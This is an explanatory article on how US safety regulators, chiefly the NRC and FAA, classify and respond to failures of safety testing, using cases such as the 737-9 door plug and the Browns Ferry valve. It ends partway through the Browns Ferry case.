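# How safety regulators respond when safety testing fails

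## What counts as a failure of safety testing

Safety testing is the checks a company does, before or during use, to show that a product, plant or procedure will not hurt people. Car makers crash prototypes into barriers, drug companies run clinical trials, and pipeline operators fill new lines with water at high pressure and look for leaks. In most hazardous industries, the law requires companies to do some of this testing, and a government agency checks that they do it. Dangerous faults still get through, and the agency then has to make the hazard safe, find out whether the company broke a rule, and decide what should happen next.

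Agencies have written procedures for responding when safety testing fails. Those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, are among the most detailed. The NRC first published its Enforcement Policy in 1980 and most recently revised it in February 2026 (NRC, 2026). Developers of AI models now face a similar problem, because their safety tests, usually called safety evaluations, can also miss a fault.

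### Defect, missed defect, violation, harm

People who say that "the testing failed" may mean different things. For example, a crack in the weld of a pressure pipe is a defect. If an inspector examines the weld and does not find the crack, the test has missed the defect. If the inspector lacked a qualification that the rules require, the company has committed a violation. If the pipe bursts and scalds someone, the result is harm.

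Any of these can occur without the others. An unqualified inspector may pass a sound weld, which is a violation without a defect. A qualified inspector may follow every rule and still pass a weld with a crack too deep for the prescribed method to detect, which is a defect without a violation. A cracked weld may also hold for forty years without causing an accident.

NRC rules define defects and violations separately. The August 2025 edition of the Enforcement Policy (NRC, 2025) defines a violation as "the failure to comply with a requirement", and counts only legally binding requirements, such as a statute, regulation, licence condition or order. A suspected breach is an "apparent violation" until NRC staff reach a final decision. The NRC revised the policy in February 2026, but its summary of the changes mentions no new definition of a violation.

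The licensing regulations, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (eCFR), define a defect in two stages. First, there must be a "deviation", meaning that a safety-relevant part departs from the technical or quality requirements in documents such as the purchase contract, the safety analysis or the construction permit. The deviation becomes a defect only if an evaluation finds that it could create a substantial safety hazard. This definition serves a reporting duty for plants under construction, and it is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. A pump built exactly to a bad drawing might not depart from any document, though most engineers would call it defective.

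### Five ways for a test to fail

Suppose a company makes a relief valve, which opens to let steam or gas out before a vessel bursts. The valve's seal stiffens in the cold, so the valve can stick shut in freezing weather. Testing could miss this defect in any of five ways.

1. No rule called for a test, or nobody did the test that a rule called for. *The maker ships the valve without ever having tried it below room temperature.*
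2. The test could not have revealed the defect. *Technicians open and close each valve a thousand times at 20°C, where the seal stays soft.*
3. Someone carried out the test badly. *The procedure calls for a trial at −20°C, but the technician takes the valve out of the freezer and leaves it on the bench for an hour first.*
4. The test gave a warning, and someone misread or ignored it. *Two valves in fifty stick during the cold trial, and the engineer in charge blames ice on the test rig.*
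5. Someone falsified the result. *The technician runs short of time on a Friday and logs fifty passes for a trial that never took place.*

These failures call for different remedies, even though they are all the same event to the owner of the burst vessel. If no rule required a cold trial, the people who wrote the rules may be as responsible for the gap as the maker, whereas a forged log points to a particular person. The classification also depends on the written procedure. If it had allowed an hour on the bench, the technician would have done nothing wrong, and the failure would lie in a test that could not have revealed the defect. Investigators therefore need the procedure as well as the result.

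### Why missing a defect is not in itself an offence

A regulator can normally punish only the breach of a requirement. The NRC, for example, may impose a civil penalty (a fine that needs no criminal conviction) for violating certain licensing provisions, rules or orders, for violating any requirement whose breach could lead to a company losing its licence, for failing to make certain reports about defects, and for breaking the rules that protect sensitive security information. These grounds do not include letting a defect through.

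The NRC applies the same reasoning to the duty to report. Suppliers of important nuclear parts must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and an officer who deliberately withholds a report can be fined personally. But the NRC does not normally cite a company for failing to report a condition it did not actually know about, though it normally does cite one that knew the facts and failed to realise it had to report them. Similarly, if test results were accurate when a company submitted them but new findings or better technology later prove them wrong, the NRC normally issues no citation, provided that the company corrects the record once the new information is available.

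There is a sensible case for judging companies on how they test rather than on whether they find every fault. No test finds everything, so a company can promise to test in a certain way but cannot promise to find every fault. A fine for each missed defect would penalize careful and careless companies alike, and it would give both a reason to keep quiet about defects they found later. However, a company can follow every written rule and still test poorly, in which case the public bears the risk.

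The NRC has a partial answer to that objection, because it can require safety measures even when there is no violation to punish. It presumes that a plant that complies with the rules is safe enough, but it can require action beyond existing regulations when new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known one is substantially more likely. The NRC may also let a plant keep running despite a violation if the violation poses no undue risk.

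Regulators do not penalize every clear breach. *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes one such case under the rules for storing spent fuel. The company that holds the certificate for a storage system changes the design, and a user of the system adopts the change without doing the separate review the rules require. If the change needed no technical adaptation at the user's site, NRC inspectors exercise discretion toward the user and concentrate on the certificate holder, which made the original change.

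### What a testing rule looks like

Regulators can punish a failure only if it breaks a requirement, so the requirement's wording matters a great deal. The main one for nuclear plants is Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50), the *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*. It dates from 1970 and has eighteen criteria, most of them a paragraph long. They apply to everything that affects the safety functions of a plant's equipment, from design and purchasing to repair. Hardly any of the text concerns particular machines. It requires the company to set, record and keep to its own pressure and temperature limits, rather than specifying them.

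Criterion XI, on test control, deals most directly with testing. The company must have a test programme that identifies all the testing needed to show that equipment "will perform satisfactorily in service". It must carry out those tests under written procedures that include the acceptance limits from the design documents. The programme covers, as appropriate, proof tests before installation, tests before the plant starts up, and tests during operation. The procedures must include steps to ensure that the preconditions for each test are met, that staff have adequate instruments and use them, and that the environmental conditions are suitable. The company must also document the results and evaluate them against the requirements, so a test is incomplete until someone has compared its result with the limit.

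Criterion V is broader, covering any activity that affects quality. Each such activity must have documented instructions, procedures or drawings that suit the circumstances and include criteria for judging whether the work succeeded, and staff must follow them. This makes a company's own procedures almost legally binding. If a plant's manual calls for a valve test every month and staff do it every two months, the plant fails to meet Criterion V even if no regulation requires monthly tests.

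Criterion XVI, on corrective action, requires the company to have measures to ensure that it promptly identifies and corrects "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures, malfunctions and defective equipment. For significant conditions, the company must also determine the cause, act to prevent a repetition, and report all this to the appropriate managers.

Criterion XVI requires a company to have measures that assure defects are promptly identified. Its wording comes closest to making a missed defect an offence, because on a literal reading a company that overlooks a defect has not promptly identified it. But since the duty is to have the measures, an inspector would naturally ask whether the company had signs of the defect that a working system would have caught.

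If the sticking valve were in a nuclear plant's safety system, the five failures would be classified very differently under these rules. In the case of the thawed valve, the technician violated Criterion V by departing from the procedure and Criterion XI by testing under the wrong conditions. The engineer who blamed ice failed to evaluate a result properly and left a malfunction uncorrected, which violates Criterion XVI. Whether he also acted wilfully depends on his state of mind. The NRC counts as wilful both deliberate violations and "careless disregard", which covers a person who is unsure whether a rule applies, knows that he may be breaking it, and goes ahead without finding out. An honest misjudgement about ice is neither. Forging the log is wilful because the NRC's definition includes falsifying information.

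The thousand cycles at room temperature are the hardest case. An inspector could argue that the company should have recognized that it needed a cold trial, or that 20°C was not a suitable condition. Criterion III, on design control, would support this argument if the company had relied on a prototype test to verify that feature of the design, because such a test must use "the most adverse design conditions". But if the valve was meant for a heated building and nobody had reason to expect frost there, the test may have fully complied with Appendix B. There may then be no violation to punish, even though the valve is still dangerous. The same applies to the missing cold trial if neither the regulations nor the design gave any reason to run one.

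Companies often buy testing from outside, but they remain responsible for it under Criterion I, which lets them delegate quality work to contractors. The NRC may cite a licence holder for its contractors' violations. Suppliers commonly take on Appendix B through a purchase contract. A supplier that breaks only such a contractual commitment receives a "notice of nonconformance", while a notice of violation is for breaches of binding law. The NRC's list of inspection reports with either kind of notice under Criterion XI, *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)*, includes a 2015 inspection of National Technical Systems, a testing company, in Huntsville, Alabama.

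In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to let licence holders choose an internationally aligned quality assurance framework instead of Appendix B.

### Who can penalise and who can only investigate

Several other US agencies enforce safety rules in their own industries. Like the NRC, each can impose penalties or seek them in court.

- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and airlines, and can ground a type of aircraft.
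- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and inspects the factories that make them.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules through citations and fines.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars and can order a recall over a safety defect, even in a car that meets every standard.
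- The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) enforces the rules for pipelines.
- The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) inspects offshore oil and gas operations.

Two further bodies investigate accidents but have no power to punish anyone for them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, including plane and train crashes. Congress modelled the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) on it in 1990. The CSB looks for causes and makes recommendations, whether or not anyone broke the law, but issues no fines or citations. It has fewer than 50 staff and a budget of about $14 million, and the White House has proposed ending its funding, arguing that the board duplicates other agencies' work.

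Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, said in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026) that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mainly determine whether a company violated existing regulations, while the Chemical Safety Board looks for the "root cause". After a toxic release at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, killed a worker in 2010, the board's investigators blamed poor planning, poor communication between plant operators and deferred maintenance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced the term "root cause" with "underlying cause" in its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026).

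The two kinds of inquiry often run at the same time. When a tank rupture in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people, OSHA, the EPA and the state's labour department were to look for violations while the board worked out how the rupture happened, as KIRO 7 reported in *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The board could conclude that inadequate testing caused such an accident even if no one had broken a rule, and an enforcement agency could fine a company for a testing violation that had nothing to do with the deaths.

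## The order in which regulators act

When a safety agency learns of a dangerous defect, it rarely knows whether anyone broke a rule, and finding out can take more than a year. People may be in danger in the meantime, so agencies try to remove the hazard first and determine fault later. They need much less evidence to stop a machine than to fine its maker.

### From discovery to closure

The NRC describes enforcement as three basic steps: its staff identify a violation, assess how serious it is, and decide how to respond. A serious case has more stages, and action to protect the public may come before most of them.

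| Step | What starts it | Who decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An inspection, an investigation, a report from the company, or an allegation that proves true | NRC inspectors and investigators | A possible violation, a known hazard, or both |
| Protective action | Signs that the public may not have adequate protection | Senior NRC officials, sometimes the Commission itself | An agreement with the company, or an order |
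| Fact-finding | A possible violation | Usually one of the NRC's regional offices | An inspection or investigation report |
| Apparent violation | Facts that point to the breach of a particular rule | The regional office, with the Office of Enforcement | A written account of the suspected breach |
| Hearing the company | The company receives that account | The company chooses what to contest | The company's explanation and its plans for repair |
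| Decision | NRC staff have considered the company's side | The regional office or, in serious cases, senior officials | A final finding, or no further action |
| Sanction | A confirmed violation | The same officials | A notice of violation, sometimes with a fine or an order |
| Verified correction | The company reports what it has repaired | NRC inspectors | Confirmation that the repair works, or further action |
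| Closure | The company has corrected the violation and paid any fine | NRC staff | A closed case |

Suppose a nuclear plant has installed the relief valve whose seal stiffens in the cold, and in January an operator finds it stuck shut. The plant reports this to the NRC. Cases often begin this way, but outsiders can also start one. The NRC's rules of procedure, in eCFR's *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order*, let anyone ask the agency in writing to act against a licence holder. The responsible official must then either act or explain the refusal in writing.

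A regional office would probably take the case, since most enforcement actions begin there (NRC Enforcement Manual, 2024). Inspectors would collect the valve's test procedures and logs and talk to the people who wrote them. If they concluded that the plant had probably broken a rule, they would tell the company about the apparent violation and hear its response, often at a conference, before making a decision.

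At the NRC, officials other than the inspectors who found a problem usually decide how to respond. Regional offices normally issue notices of violation and propose fines, under the direction of the Office of Enforcement in Washington. The executive director and two deputies have the authority to approve more serious actions, but delegate much of it to the head of that office. The commissioners, who run the agency, receive written notice of every case with a fine or an order. The NRC listed no change to these arrangements when it revised its policy in February 2026. When a policy changes between the discovery of a problem and the decision, staff consider both versions and typically apply the more lenient one.

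A notice of violation is mainly a demand for correction. The NRC can require the company to reply, normally within 20 days, with the steps it has taken, those it still plans and the date by which it will fully comply. For the stuck valve, a new seal might be enough if the plant has only one such valve, but if it has forty, inspectors would also want to know about the condition of the others.

A fine takes longer. The NRC first proposes an amount, and the company has 20 days to pay or to object in writing. A senior official then drops, reduces or imposes the fine, and the company has another 20 days to ask for a hearing. If the company still does not pay, the NRC can refer the debt to the Attorney General. A company that disputes a fine can argue its case three times before it has to pay: at the conference, in its written answer and at the hearing.

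The NRC may reopen a closed case if, for example, someone deliberately withheld information that would have affected the outcome. If its staff later notice something they could have found at the time, the NRC normally leaves the case closed unless the public would otherwise lack adequate protection.

### Why protective action needs less proof

If the valve might stick again tonight, the plant cannot wait for all this to finish. The NRC has several ways to act sooner.

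The mildest measure is a confirmatory action letter, which records the safety steps a company has agreed to take. For example, a plant might agree to keep its reactor shut down until it has tested every relief valve at −20°C. The letter is an administrative measure rather than a sanction, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the company to honor the agreement and can issue an order if it does not.

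When the NRC does not know enough to choose a response, it can issue a demand for information. Its staff describe the suspected violations or hazardous conditions and ask for an answer under oath, normally within 20 days. Licence holders must reply, while others, such as a valve maker without a licence, may decline. The NRC can still issue an order to those who decline.

An order is the strongest of these tools. The NRC can use one to change, suspend or revoke a licence, or to make a company stop a particular activity. The recipient can ordinarily have a hearing before the order takes effect. But if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful, the NRC can make the order effective at once, and the recipient must comply before any challenge is heard.

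The NRC also needs only "adequate evidence" to uphold immediate effect, which the agency's licensing board described in a 2005 case as reliable, probative and substantial but short of a preponderance. A preponderance, the usual standard in civil cases, means that the claim is more likely true than false. The staff in that case had to show adequate evidence that the company had violated a requirement, and that the violation was either wilful or risky enough to need immediate action. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) settled that the company must start the challenge and produce evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error, but that NRC staff must then persuade the presiding officer that immediate effect is justified. The officer should generally rule within about 15 days and cannot suspend the order in the meantime.

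Fines and protective orders should require different proof. A fine depends on what has already happened, so the NRC has to name the date, the facts and the exact provision that the company violated. A protective order depends on what might happen next, and the rules allow the NRC to base one on "potentially hazardous conditions" rather than a violation. If inspectors think there is a one-in-three chance that the valve will stick when it is needed, that doesn't prove that anyone has done anything wrong, but few people would want to run the reactor with that risk.

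The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the NRC shuts a plant for two weeks over a valve that turns out to be sound, the owner loses two weeks of revenue, but leaving a plant running with a valve that sticks could lead to an irreversible accident.

The low standard of proof can still harm people who have a good defence. In January 2006 the NRC issued an immediately effective order that barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, from the industry for five years. The agency accused him of deliberately contributing to incomplete or inaccurate statements about the plant. A federal jury convicted him over the statements, but the NRC's licensing board ruled in his favour in 2009, and the Commission upheld that decision in 2010. The jury could have convicted him for deliberately avoiding the truth, whereas the NRC's rule required actual knowledge. By the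 time the board ruled, he had served more than three and a half years of the ban. Geisen never used the faster procedure for challenging an order's immediate effect, so his case does not show how well that procedure works.

Shutting something down can also create hazards. For instance, a hospital may depend on a plant's power. NRC staff must consult the commissioners before taking an enforcement action that involves weighing the dangers of stopping a plant against those of letting it run.

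### The 737-9 door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the plane carried 171 passengers and six crew, none of whom was seriously injured. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026).

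This was a failure of manufacturing control and inspection, not of a test of the plane's design. It is still a useful example because the FAA's response included most of the steps above, and their dates are well documented.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft on 6 January (FAA, *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, 2024), before establishing whether Boeing had broken any rule. It opened an investigation into that question alongside the grounding, while the NTSB looked for the cause of the accident.

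Before it could fly again, each aircraft had to pass an inspection of specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings, and a detailed visual check of both door plugs. Mechanics also had to retighten fasteners and repair any damage. The FAA would release a plane only after confirming that its plugs matched the original design, which it considered safe. The planes were therefore grounded, corrected and checked long before anyone decided on a penalty.

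The inspections could not show whether Boeing was still making the same kind of mistake on new planes. The FAA therefore announced an audit of the 737-9 production line and its suppliers. It also barred Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production beyond 38 planes a month. In February 2024 the head of the FAA, Mike Whitaker, told Boeing to produce a comprehensive plan to improve safety and quality.

The audit found problems beyond the missing bolts. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages, failed 7 of 13, according to New York Times figures cited in Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). Whitaker said the problems were more than paperwork and included how workers managed tools and the order in which they did their work. The FAA also put more inspectors in both companies' factories.

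Michigan Public reported that in June 2025, after a 17-month investigation, the NTSB blamed both Boeing, for poor control of its production and safety, and the FAA, whose inspections and audits had not worked. The FAA was therefore about to penalize Boeing for failures that the FAA's own inspectors had helped let through. A separate investigator is valuable because an enforcement agency has little incentive to find fault with itself.

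On 12 September 2025, some twenty months after the accident, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319. They covered hundreds of quality system violations at the Boeing and Spirit factories between September 2023 and February 2024, including some connected with the door plug. Boeing had also sought airworthiness certificates for two aircraft that were not fit to fly. A Boeing employee had pressed a colleague in the unit that carries out certification work on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague had already decided that the plane did not comply.

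Boeing had 30 days to respond. It paid the full amount in January 2026, but the payment did not become public until the FAA confirmed it to Reuters in September (BNN Bloomberg, *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, 2026).

The restrictions ended separately from the penalty. The FAA lifted the production cap in October 2025, before Boeing had paid the fine, but kept its increased oversight in place, according to AVweb's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*. In January 2024, the agency had said it would consider giving some of Boeing's delegated safety work to independent third parties. Instead, in July 2026, it restored Boeing's full responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates, according to Daleo's *Boeing Quietly Paid $3.1M Fine Related to 2024 Door Plug Incident*.

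Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a committee that investigated Boeing, called the fine inadequate and said that such sums are "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business". He has a point, since $3.1 million is a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. The FAA replied that it had imposed the largest fine the law allowed. Boeing also spent about 21 months under a limit on production of its best-selling plane, which probably mattered far more to the company than the fine did.

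### Medicines and cars

The FDA usually responds more gradually to poor manufacturing of medicines. If inspectors see possible violations at a factory, they list them on Form 483 and give it to the managers at the end of the inspection. The list is not a final finding. If the company replies within 15 business days, the FDA considers the reply before deciding whether to send a warning letter.

In a warning letter, the FDA lists the violations and asks the company for a plan to correct them. The letter carries no fine, but the FDA publishes it and may delay approval of other medicines from the same factory. If the company still does not fix the problems, the government can ask a federal court for an injunction. Companies often settle by agreeing to a consent decree, which a judge can enforce. A decree may stop production until an outside expert has checked the factory and the FDA is satisfied.

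This process gives a company several chances to improve, which makes sense for poor record-keeping or a badly designed cleaning procedure. It would be far too slow for a contaminated medicine that patients are already taking, so the company normally recalls the medicine without waiting for a warning letter. The FDA can ask for a recall, but for most medicines it cannot order one. Protecting patients quickly therefore depends largely on the company's cooperation and its fear of the consequences of refusing.

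NHTSA's work centres on recalls. A car maker that determines that one of its models has a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days and then offer owners a free remedy. A recall does not require proof that the company tested the car badly. If the company denies that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall, though most companies recall the cars before they are ordered to.

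In these cases, regulators often penalize companies for reporting defects late. In February 2014, General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. In May it agreed to pay a $35 million civil penalty for reporting the defect to NHTSA too late, rather than for the switch's design. Penalizing delay gives a company a reason to report a defect that its tests missed, because it can still avoid a penalty by reporting promptly.

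### Does gradual escalation work?

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory behind processes like the FDA's, which presents enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator should normally start at the base by persuading the company to comply, and most cases should end there. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator should move up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and finally suspend or revoke the company's licence. It should move back down when the company cooperates.

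Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators who punish every lapse antagonize companies that would have complied if asked, and spend their time on disputes, while some companies take advantage of regulators who only persuade. A regulator who starts gently but can become severe gives even a cynical company a reason to cooperate early.

The threat of escalation can be more effective than a steady fine. Suppose fixing a leaking filter would cost a plant $100,000. If the fine is $5,000 a year, the owner may prefer to pay it indefinitely. If the fine is $5,000 the first time but $500,000 for a repeat violation, the owner has a strong reason to fix the filter after the first fine, and the regulator may never have to collect the larger one.

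Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer tested this idea in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), using EPA records of inspections, violations, fines and investments at US industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations as a "high priority violator". The plant then faces closer scrutiny and higher fines until it resolves its violations.

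The economists had no otherwise identical country without escalation to compare with this system, so they built a model in which a plant's owner decides each quarter whether to invest in reducing pollution. The owner weighs the cost of investing now against the inspections, fines and high-priority status that waiting may bring. The economists chose the costs in the model so that its plants behaved like those in the records, and let these costs vary between plants. They then simulated what would happen if the EPA ignored a plant's history when setting fines but kept total fines the same. In the simulation, the damage from pollution rose by 164 percent.

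That is a large effect, and it supports the claim that escalation can achieve more compliance without more punishment. But it comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model's assumptions, including that owners understand the enforcement system and plan ahead. The study also concerns the upper part of the pyramid much more than the base, because it compares fines that depend on a plant's record with fines that do not. It provides little evidence on whether friendly persuasion is a good way to start.

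A more serious problem with applying the result to failures of safety testing is that escalation requires the regulator to have a second chance to act. Air pollution usually does its damage gradually, and a plant that breaks the rules this quarter will probably still be there for the EPA to inspect next quarter. But a reactor accident or a plane crash may be the first clear sign that a company's testing was poor, and by then a warning letter is too late to prevent the harm.

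Boeing's history gives this objection some support. Under a 2015 agreement with the FAA, the company paid $12 million in penalties and promised to meet targets for improving its compliance, with further penalties if it fell short. The FAA later charged it another $5.4 million because it had missed some targets and some managers had not given compliance enough priority. Two 737 MAX planes crashed during the five years of the agreement, and the door plug blew out a few years after it ended. The fines for the violations around that accident were smaller, at about a quarter of the initial 2015 payment. We cannot tell how Boeing would have behaved without the agreement, but graduated penalties did not prevent serious failures.

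Defenders of the pyramid can reply that protective action does not have to wait for escalation. The FAA grounded the affected Boeing planes the day after a door plug failed, without first sending a warning letter to see whether the company would cooperate. A regulator can act quickly against a danger while escalating punishment gradually, and the NRC's separate standards of proof allow for this.

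This reply is right, but it applies only once someone knows about the hazard. The grounding protected people who would have flown on other 737-9s, but it came a day after the Alaska Airlines flight. The 177 people on that flight were lucky to survive a defect that both Boeing's and the FAA's inspections had missed.

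## How a violation is graded by severity

Once a regulator has dealt with the hazard and established a violation, it grades the violation by severity. The grade affects how senior the official approving the response must be and whether the company risks a fine. Testing failures are hard to grade because a bad test can cause harm only indirectly, by leaving in place a defect that may later hurt someone.

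### The four factors

NRC staff consider a violation's actual and potential consequences, its effect on the agency's ability to oversee the company, and whether anyone acted wilfully. In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, the agency's chairman, David Wright, approved a draft of the 2026 policy that explains each factor.

Actual consequences include a release of radiation, an exposure above the legal limit, damage to the reactor core and the loss of an important safety barrier. The relief valve with the stiff seal would have an actual consequence only if a vessel burst because the valve stayed shut. A violation has potential consequences if there is a credible scenario in which such an event could have happened. The valve would meet this test if it would have stuck in a hard frost, even if no hard frost came that winter.

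A violation can also matter because it makes the NRC's work harder. Examples include giving the agency incomplete information, failing to file a required report, and changing a plant without required approval. Inspectors rely on a plant's records for what they cannot observe themselves, so the NRC treats even an accidental failure to report as important, though it does not assume that the unreported problem was dangerous. Staff also consider whether the failure influenced an agency decision and how senior the people involved were.

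Staff judge wilfulness by considering the person's position, training and intentions, and whether anyone gained from the violation. A manager who forges fifty passing test results to earn a bonus will therefore fare worse than a trainee who carelessly skips a step. A company can also make a minor violation more serious by refusing to correct it.

The factors can conflict. If a technician forges the cold-trial log and every valve later proves sound, the violation has no actual consequences and few potential ones, but it is wilful and has misled the regulator.

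### Severity levels

The NRC traditionally gives each violation a severity level from I to IV, with minor violations below the scale.

| Level | Consequences that occurred or could have occurred | Typical case involving a safety system |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | The system failed when the plant actually needed it to prevent or limit a serious event |
| II | Significant | The system could not have done its job for an extended period |
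| III | Moderate | The system could not have done its job for a relatively short period |
| IV | None, or very slight potential ones | The problem was more than a minor concern |
| Minor | Less than level IV | The company must correct it, but inspectors do not normally put it in their reports |

A valve that stays shut while pressure rises dangerously is a level I case. If the pressure never rises, level II fits better for a valve that has been stuck for a year, and level III for one that has been stuck for a few days. The NRC does not define "extended" or "relatively short" in days. It publishes examples for each kind of activity, but its staff do not have to follow them.

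Wilful violations typically get at least level III. At that level, what the NRC calls escalated enforcement begins, and a fine becomes a serious possibility.

### When a company's report turns out to be wrong

A company that trusts a bad test will usually have told the regulator that the equipment works, so testing failures often result in false statements. The severity of an inaccurate statement depends partly on what the NRC would have done with the right information. If company officials misled the agency and the truth would probably have changed its decision, the violation is typically level III or more severe. If the statement influenced the agency but the decision would probably have been the same, the violation is typically level IV.

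The NRC normally doesn't cite a company for a result that was accurate when submitted but later proves wrong, as long as the company corrects it. For example, a plant might report that a crack is three millimetres deep, using the best scanner available. Two years later, a better scanner shows that the crack was five millimetres deep all along. If the plant sends in the new figure as soon as it has it, the NRC normally won't cite it for the first report, but the plant loses that protection if it withholds the figure.

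If the technician misread the first scanner, however, the report was inaccurate when the plant sent it. Even then, the NRC generally takes no action if the company finds and promptly corrects the mistake before the agency relies on the report or asks about it. In other cases, staff consider how easy the error was to detect, how quickly the company corrected it, and who found it.

This rule is sensible because a company that faced punishment for every outdated result would have a reason not to buy the better scanner. It is hardest to apply when the company already had the new information in its files but nobody had looked at it properly.

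### Colours for reactor findings

The NRC grades most violations at working reactors green, white, yellow or red, in increasing order of how much they raised the risk of an accident. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets out the method. Staff must first identify a "performance deficiency", meaning the company failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. They then estimate how much the deficiency increased the risk. If a pump breaks because of a bad maintenance procedure, the procedure is the deficiency, and the colour depends on how much risk the broken pump added. If the pump broke through no fault of the company, staff assign no colour, however dangerous the breakdown was.

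The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that badly damage the reactor's fuel. Staff may also estimate the frequency of large early releases, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have time to leave. The colour depends on how much the problem increased these frequencies.

| Colour | Added core damage accidents per year | Added large early releases per year | Significance, 2020 wording | Significance, 2026 wording |
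|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 1 in 10,000,000 | Very low | Very low |
| White | Above green, up to 1 in 100,000 | Above green, up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Low to moderate | Low |
| Yellow | Above white, up to 1 in 10,000 | Above white, up to 1 in 100,000 | Substantial | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | More than 1 in 100,000 | High | High |

The grade also depends on how long the fault lasted. Suppose a broken valve adds 2 in 10,000 to the yearly frequency of core damage for as long as it stays broken. Staff multiply this by roughly the fraction of a year that the fault lasted. A full year gives 2 in 10,000 (red), a month about 1.7 in 100,000 (yellow), a week about 4 in 1,000,000 (white), and a day about 1 in 2,000,000 (green). A plant with better tests would have found the same fault sooner, which could have lowered the grade.

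Often nobody knows when the equipment failed. In its *Significance Determination Process* (2020), the NRC told staff to assume in such cases that the equipment had been out of order for half the time since it was last definitely shown to work. A test that could not have revealed the fault doesn't count as showing this, so a plant that relies on such a test may be assigned a much longer failure period.

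The NRC has softened its descriptions of white and yellow without moving the thresholds, as the last two columns of the table show, so the same valve would get the same colour as before but sound less serious to a newspaper reader. The description of red has also changed, from a decline in performance that "is associated with" an unacceptable loss of safety margin in 2020 to one that "may be associated with" such a loss by May 2026. In February 2026 the NRC removed the verbal descriptions of the colours from its Enforcement Policy, and in July it updated the definitions of white and yellow in its Enforcement Manual.

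In 2026 the NRC also rewrote the criteria that separate minor problems from green findings, and this change could matter more in practice. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the aim was to make these decisions less subjective and bring enforcement closer to the actual effect on public safety, and the agency expects to document fewer findings of very low significance. NRC Commissioner Crowell had likewise argued in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (2025) for tying severity levels as closely as possible to the significance of the underlying issue. The new criteria should save inspectors time on trivial problems. But they will also leave fewer written records of small testing lapses, and a series of these may be the only early sign of a poor testing programme.

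Some reactor violations still get severity levels, including wilful violations, those with actual consequences, and those that may interfere with the NRC's oversight. One event can produce both kinds of grade. If a worker deliberately botches a repair and leaves a pump unable to run, the NRC can give the deliberate act a severity level and the state of the pump a colour. Violations that get only a colour do not normally lead to fines.

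### The stuck valve at Browns Ferry

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, operates Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant with three reactors in northern Alabama. TVA reported to the NRC that on 23 October 2010, with Unit 1 shut down for refuelling, a valve failed to open when operators tried to start a cooling loop. The valve's disc, which blocks the flow of water, had come off the stem that lifts it and stuck in its seat, so the stem could still move up and down without moving the disc.

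The plant's safety plans relied on the same loop to cool the reactor core in some accidents, including certain fires. Unit 1's licence allowed it to operate for seven days with the loop out of action before it had to shut down. The loop was last known to work on 12 March 2009, about nineteen months earlier. The disc may have come loose even before that. TVA thought it came loose before October 2008, while the NRC thought it could have done so at any time after workers reassembled the valve in 2006.

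TVA had been testing the valve every three months by opening and closing it and watching the indicator lights. Under another procedure, staff checked the valve's position by eye. Both tests tracked the movement of the stem, but neither could show whether the disc was moving with it. Measuring flow or pressure might have shown this. In its *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding* (2011), NRC pointed out that discs had separated from stems at Browns Ferry before. It had also warned plants in 1995 that, for some types of valve, a moving stem does not prove that the disc is still attached.

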